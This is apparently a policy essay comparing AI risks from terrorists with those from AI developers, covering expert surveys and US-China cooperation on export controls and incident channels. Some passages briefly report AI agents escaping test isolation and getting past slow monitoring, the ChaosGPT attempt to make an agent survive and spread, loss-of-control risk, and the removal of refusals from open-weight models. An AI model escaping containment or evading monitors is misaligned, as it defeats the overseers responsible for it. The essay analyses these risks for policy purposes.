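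Their objection to concentrated power is harder to reconcile with their own measures. A ban on publishing expert-level virology models would leave the strongest ones with a few companies, and the chip registry would give governments a detailed record of who has computing power. Both measures might be worthwhile, but they would give more control to the companies and governments that the critics consider most dangerous.

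### The case for focusing on rogue actors

Governments can already hold developers to account in ways that don't work on terrorists. OpenAI has an address, money and managers who can appear in court, and California sued it four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can sue an anonymous group whose members expect to die. A supporter of denial can argue that a special policy for rogue actors makes sense because ordinary law doesn't restrain them, even if they aren't the largest risk.

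Supporters can also point to how large the worst attack could be. Damage to a server stays in one place, but a pathogen copies itself, so a small release can grow into a pandemic. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it favours defenders, and would have governments restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm that grows without limit. They would restrict technologies that enable engineered pandemics or attacks on badly maintained infrastructure.

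An unlikely attack can still pose a large risk if it would kill enough people. The World Health Organization estimated that the covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If, purely for illustration, the chance that AI helps terrorists cause a pandemic that bad this century were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 149,000 deaths, about 2,000 times the number linked to AI-assisted violence so far. On these assumptions, a government would be right to worry about such a pandemic even if it had never seen an attempt to cause one.

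The same reasoning also counts against focusing on rogue actors, because a complete loss of control over AI could kill everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, a chance of about 1 in 55,000 of that happening would produce the same expected toll of 149,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Anyone who gives that figure even a little weight should rank loss of control above bioterrorism. Severity is a good reason to care more about pandemics than about ordinary accidents, but it doesn't justify caring more about terrorists than about AI developers.

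Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both calculations. They say such probabilities are personal judgements, based on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. They compare misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The true chance was either 0 or 100 per cent, and more observation settled which. War is different, in their view, because further study can't remove the uncertainty. If they are right, governments should fund research into whether catastrophic misalignment is possible before they reorganise policy around it.

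The risks of terrorism and uncontrolled AI also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one person could cause a loss of control by telling a capable agent without safeguards to survive and spread. Someone tried this in 2023 with a program called ChaosGPT, which achieved nothing. Keeping the strongest model weights away from such people would reduce both risks.

### What experts rank highest

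Saeri and colleagues offer the closest thing to a direct comparison. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to estimate how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They answered once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

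| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, however the harm comes about | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks by people using AI | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

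Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top, which supports taking deliberate misuse seriously. But the category doesn't separate terrorists from governments, and it includes autonomous weapons and state hacking, so rogue actors account for only part of the 21 per cent. Concentrated power and competition, which mainly concern AI's builders, are not far behind. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the order of these five risks means little.

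The survey can't be used to give each actor a share of the total risk, because its 24 risks overlap and one disaster could count under several of them. A question about which three risks worried the experts most comes closer to an answer. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks more often than any other risk, but only 26.8 per cent included it, compared with 23.5 per cent for concentration of power, even though the weapons and cyberattacks category covers far more than rogue actors.

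These numbers should be read with caution. The survey's definition of catastrophe treats a $100 billion loss and a million deaths as the same level of harm, so the results can't show whether bioterrorism would be much deadlier than the other risks. The percentages are also high compared with those from forecasting tournaments, which have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though for a much worse event with at least 800 million deaths. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people may choose a field because it worries them, which could inflate the ratings.

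### Which risk is easier to reduce?

As the last column of the table shows, the experts expected sensible measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, from misaligned AI by almost half, and from weapons and cyberattacks by about two fifths. The differences are small, and Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague, so each expert may have pictured a different policy. Still, the survey doesn't suggest that the risks created by AI's builders are harder to reduce than those from weapons and cyberattacks.

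They may be easier for practical reasons. A few companies, most of them in the United States, train the strongest models, and governments know where those companies are. A rule that made developers cut their test systems off from the internet, or report every escape within a day, would need no foreign inspectors. The experts also held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks.

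It is politically easier for a government to restrict sales to foreign buyers than to regulate its own AI companies. Foreign buyers have no vote and little influence on it, while domestic companies can lobby and warn that a rule would help China. This may help explain why American chip controls are much more developed than any binding rules on how American companies test their agents. Bonta had to rely on public nuisance and unfair competition law, neither of which California wrote with AI in mind.

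The critics may exaggerate how much denial crowds out other work. BIS would probably not be the agency supervising AI tests, and California has no role in chip controls. According to Stan, some lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches in the same year that Congress advanced its chip bills. Some security work also serves both aims, since measures that keep a thief from copying model weights make it harder for an escaped agent to copy them.

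### The proposals and their use in politics

The criticism that nonproliferation ignores the risk from AI developers mostly does not apply to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues name three threats to national security: competition between states, terrorism and loss of control. They do not claim that terrorism is the largest. They say that loss of control would be highly likely if a developer let AI systems improve one another at full speed, and they advise against trying this for now.

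Under the proposals, developers would also train models to defer to people, keep risky systems off outside networks, and monitor them constantly, with human review as a last check. OpenAI's agents got past two of these defences in July because the isolation failed and the monitoring was slow.

The critique holds against the proposal itself on the question of enforcement. Chip buyers would face licences, inspections, fines and criminal charges, while the containment measures are steps that a project "could consider implementing". Hendrycks and colleagues want liability for misuse and legal limits on what AI agents may do, but they don't propose inspectors for a company's own tests. The threat of sabotage in their proposal wouldn't fill this gap, since no government is likely to attack a data centre over a badly isolated test.

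The objection has more force against politicians who adopt only the chip controls. A senator who cites bioterrorism to support a ban on chip sales to China, and then opposes safety rules for American developers because China might win, is using the fear of one threat to avoid dealing with another. A narrower version of the objection applies to the export rules of 2025 and 2026. They slow Chinese developers, who also build strong systems, so they restrain more than minor actors. But none of the rules would have required OpenAI to isolate its agents better.

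## Would the United States and China cooperate to keep AI from terrorists?

American companies build most of the strongest closed AI models, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight ones. A terrorist group needs only one dangerous model from either country, so neither government can solve the problem alone. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous American model gets out in a given year, through theft or publication, and *q* the chance for a Chinese one. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one gets out is

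$$P = 1 - (1 - p)(1 - q)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 per cent and *q* is 60 per cent, which makes *P* 68 per cent. If the United States stopped every leak at home, *P* would fall only to 60 per cent. If China had already cut *q* to 20 per cent, the same American effort would lower *P* from 36 to 20 per cent, twice the reduction.

### Why they might want the same thing

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations, even rivals, have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. A pandemic started by a cult in the United States or China would reach the other country within weeks, whichever was ahead in AI. Terrorists have also attacked China and its citizens abroad. Attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in 2014, and Baloch separatists killed two Chinese engineers outside Karachi airport in 2024.

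The United States and China share an interest in keeping AI from terrorists, but less of one in keeping it from the small pariah states that *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls "rogue actors". Beijing has less reason than Washington to keep AI from North Korea, its treaty ally, or from Iran, which sold China most of its exported oil before the 2026 war.

The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. China blames many attacks on the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group that the UN Security Council listed in 2002 with American support. In 2020 the United States took the group off one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. China also applies the label to exiled Uyghur activists whom Western governments regard as peaceful. Agreement is easier on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, because both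 governments accept the Security Council's sanctions against them.

### What made nuclear cooperation possible

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Their delegations jointly chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva and presented identical drafts in August 1967, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Both countries gave up little under the treaty because they kept their own weapons. Washington did make one concession by dropping a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a share in controlling the bomb.

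Like the two superpowers in 1967, the United States and China could settle a lot between them, since they have the vast majority of the world's computing power, as Klyman and Piliero note. But Washington is trying to keep the best chips from China, whereas neither superpower was trying to keep uranium from the other in 1967. Beijing could therefore see a joint rule as a way to make the American lead permanent. It reacted that way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it denounced as a superpower plot and didn't join until 1992, even though it had tested a bomb in 1964 and would have been one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

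The Nunn–Lugar programme went much further. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. American money paid for fences, locks, transport and the destruction of missiles, and the programme eventually helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Russia accepted foreign inspectors at military sites because it was short of money and both governments feared theft. As Russia recovered and relations soured, it let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear material the following year.

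The fear of theft carries over to AI, since badly guarded model weights in Hangzhou endanger Americans too, but the other conditions don't. China isn't short of money, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to open its server rooms to engineers whose government wants to slow it down. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, but the exchanges broke down amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

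In a smaller, more encouraging case, the United States and China worked together to remove highly enriched uranium from a research reactor that China had supplied to Nigeria. The reactor held only about a kilogram, far too little for a bomb, but it is in Kaduna State, in the north, and officials worried about Boko Haram. In 2018 the two countries, with help from several others, replaced the fuel and flew the uranium back to China. Neither the United States nor China gave up anything it valued, and the result was easy to check. It is hard to think of an AI equivalent, because a downloaded model can't be taken back.

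### Sharing the locks

During the Cold War, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming them. Klyman and Piliero write that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union. American officials described the idea publicly from 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy it, but it is less clear how much technical detail they passed on. Sharing made sense because a lock makes a weapon harder to steal or misuse without making it more powerful.

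Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, has called for "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that Americans would want their competitors to use. One candidate is a filter that recognises questions about making a pathogen. It doesn't improve a model's other abilities, so an American company could share it with a Chinese company without losing much of its competitive advantage.

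Other safety methods make AI products better. Researchers interested in AI safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. American officials would be reluctant to share the next such method with China.

Safeguards also have to be hard to remove. A thief can't easily bypass a good permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. Sharing filters would therefore help with models that Chinese companies run on their own servers but do little about models whose weights they publish.

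A government that receives security technology also has to trust it. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal but reportedly withheld permissive action links, the code locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, partly to protect its own secrets. Pakistanis, for their part, suspected that American devices might contain a hidden off switch. Chinese authorities raised a similar suspicion about Nvidia's chips in 2025.

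### Would China guard its chips?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if the United States treats AI chips like fissile material, China may do so too. China's nuclear record gives this some support. American officials believe that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, but by 2004 it had joined both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

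That change took about 20 years. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in return the United States allowed American companies to sell China reactors in 1998. A similar bargain on AI would offer China a dependable supply of chips in return for controls on where they went next. The American licences for Nvidia's H200 could have been a start, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips while China builds its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

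China is also the main target of the existing chip rules. At a briefing on 17 November 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. A government with this view is unlikely to adopt the same system, and smuggled chips may be an even larger obstacle. To track every advanced chip in China, Beijing would have to record the smuggled ones too. If it shared the records, American prosecutors would have a list of leads, and Chinese companies would lose chips they can't replace.

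Beijing could more easily control its own exports. China's export control law took effect in 2020, and Beijing has since used licensing to restrict rare earth sales. If Huawei began selling large numbers of AI chips abroad, officials could require export licences to keep the chips from terrorist groups. But Huawei would be a new supplier looking for customers, and strict checks would reduce its sales. The security gain would also be small, since a group needs only about 13 H100s to run a trillion-weight model.

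### What the two governments have said about terrorists

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and organised criminals. No joint statement by the two governments has been as explicit. The initiative also opposes obstructing other countries' AI development through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, a passage plainly aimed at American export controls.

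A Chinese standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration raised a similar concern about weapons and cyberattacks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the same plan, it encouraged American developers to release open-weight models and told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

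A Chinese regulation in force since August 2023 forbids AI services from producing content that promotes terrorism or extremism. But it applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it doesn't cover someone in Nigeria who has downloaded a Chinese model.

Earlier joint statements addressed related risks but did not settle the question. In November 2023 both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union expressed particular concern about the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's own misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

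### The talks of 2026

The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led an exchange on AI in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The only known reference to non-state actors comes from Bessent. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, he said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors.

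On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China instead called the arrangement an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Guo's remarks in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Trump has since said that his government opposes any form of globalist regulation of AI. The two governments therefore disagree about where a wider rule against terrorist use would come from, although both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540.

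On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

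Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements. Neither account mentions terrorists. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised in writing to hold a dialogue on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI.

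Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the officials' own round for a later date, 27 November. The report was published before then, so it isn't evidence that the officials met or that non-state actors were on the agenda.

Warm relations between the leaders don't guarantee quick results. After the September visit, Beijing announced a memorandum between the two armed forces on preventing accidents. In November the South China Morning Post reported that they were still working on it and that progress had been slow amid differing views within the American government, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Preventing collisions at sea is an older and better-understood problem than anything on the AI agenda.

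### What an incident channel would cost

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. China is probably closer to the first step, because it already requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. In the United States, California requires large AI developers to report some safety incidents, but no federal law does.

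Each side would also have to reveal embarrassing failures, and sometimes a weakness the other could exploit before anyone fixed it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Terrorism belongs in the second category, where one side could warn the other that a particular group had been asking a model about a particular pathogen. The warning would reveal something about how a company or intelligence agency monitors users, but it wouldn't make the sender look careless.

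Rivals have passed on warnings like this before. In early 2024 the United States privately warned Iran and Russia about planned attacks by Islamic State's Afghan branch. Bombers still killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman, and gunmen killed more than 140 at a concert hall near Moscow. Putin had publicly dismissed the American warnings as blackmail three days before the Moscow attack. The United States could easily warn Russia even during the war in Ukraine, but the warning could help only if the Russian government believed it.

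Cyberattacks are a harder subject for the channel because the line between criminals and the state is unclear. Documents leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that it had hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. If an American official reported a similar company as a non-state attacker, the Chinese government would be investigating its own contractor.

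### What the other steps would cost

Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposed, would carry little risk for general procedures, such as how long testers should try to get past a model's refusals. Sharing the most useful tests would be riskier, because questions that measure whether a model can help make a weapon contain hints about how to make one, and some of the nuclear questions draw on secrets that American law forbids officials to share. The exchange would also be lopsided, because Washington can already get most of the information China would offer. American and British testers can download Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and examine them without permission, while Chinese testers can reach the leading American models only through a company's servers, if at all.

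Shared rules on releasing dangerous model weights would do more to prevent terrorism than other forms of cooperation, but they would also require the largest concessions from China. By releasing weights openly, Chinese developers have gained users around the world, including people who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China. American companies could accept a ban on publishing expert-level virology models and still sell access to their closed ones. Beijing has reason to object to that, just as it found the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair.

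The United States and China would be closer to agreement if the rule covered only a few dangerous abilities and left developers free to publish everything else. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 suggests that some Chinese developers will accept limits, though the company then published the weights. Washington would have to compromise too, because its policy encourages open-weight models and it has no rule on dangerous releases to offer as an example. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would also have to agree.

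The difficulty with customer checks by cloud providers is what happens to the names. Washington wouldn't want to give Beijing a list that might include Uyghur exiles. Chinese companies would worry that the checks helped Washington enforce its remote-access rule, which already makes data centres find out whether their customers' owners are Chinese. The checks themselves look easier. China already requires people to register for internet services under their real names. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but never completed the rule, so American providers would bear most of the new cost.

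Without exchanging any names, the two governments could each have their own providers check customers against the UN Security Council's terrorist list, which includes Boko Haram and its offshoot ISWAP. This would require almost nothing of China and modest regulation in the United States. It would mainly stop careless applicants, because a terrorist group can send someone whose name isn't on any list, and most people who attack alone have never been on one.
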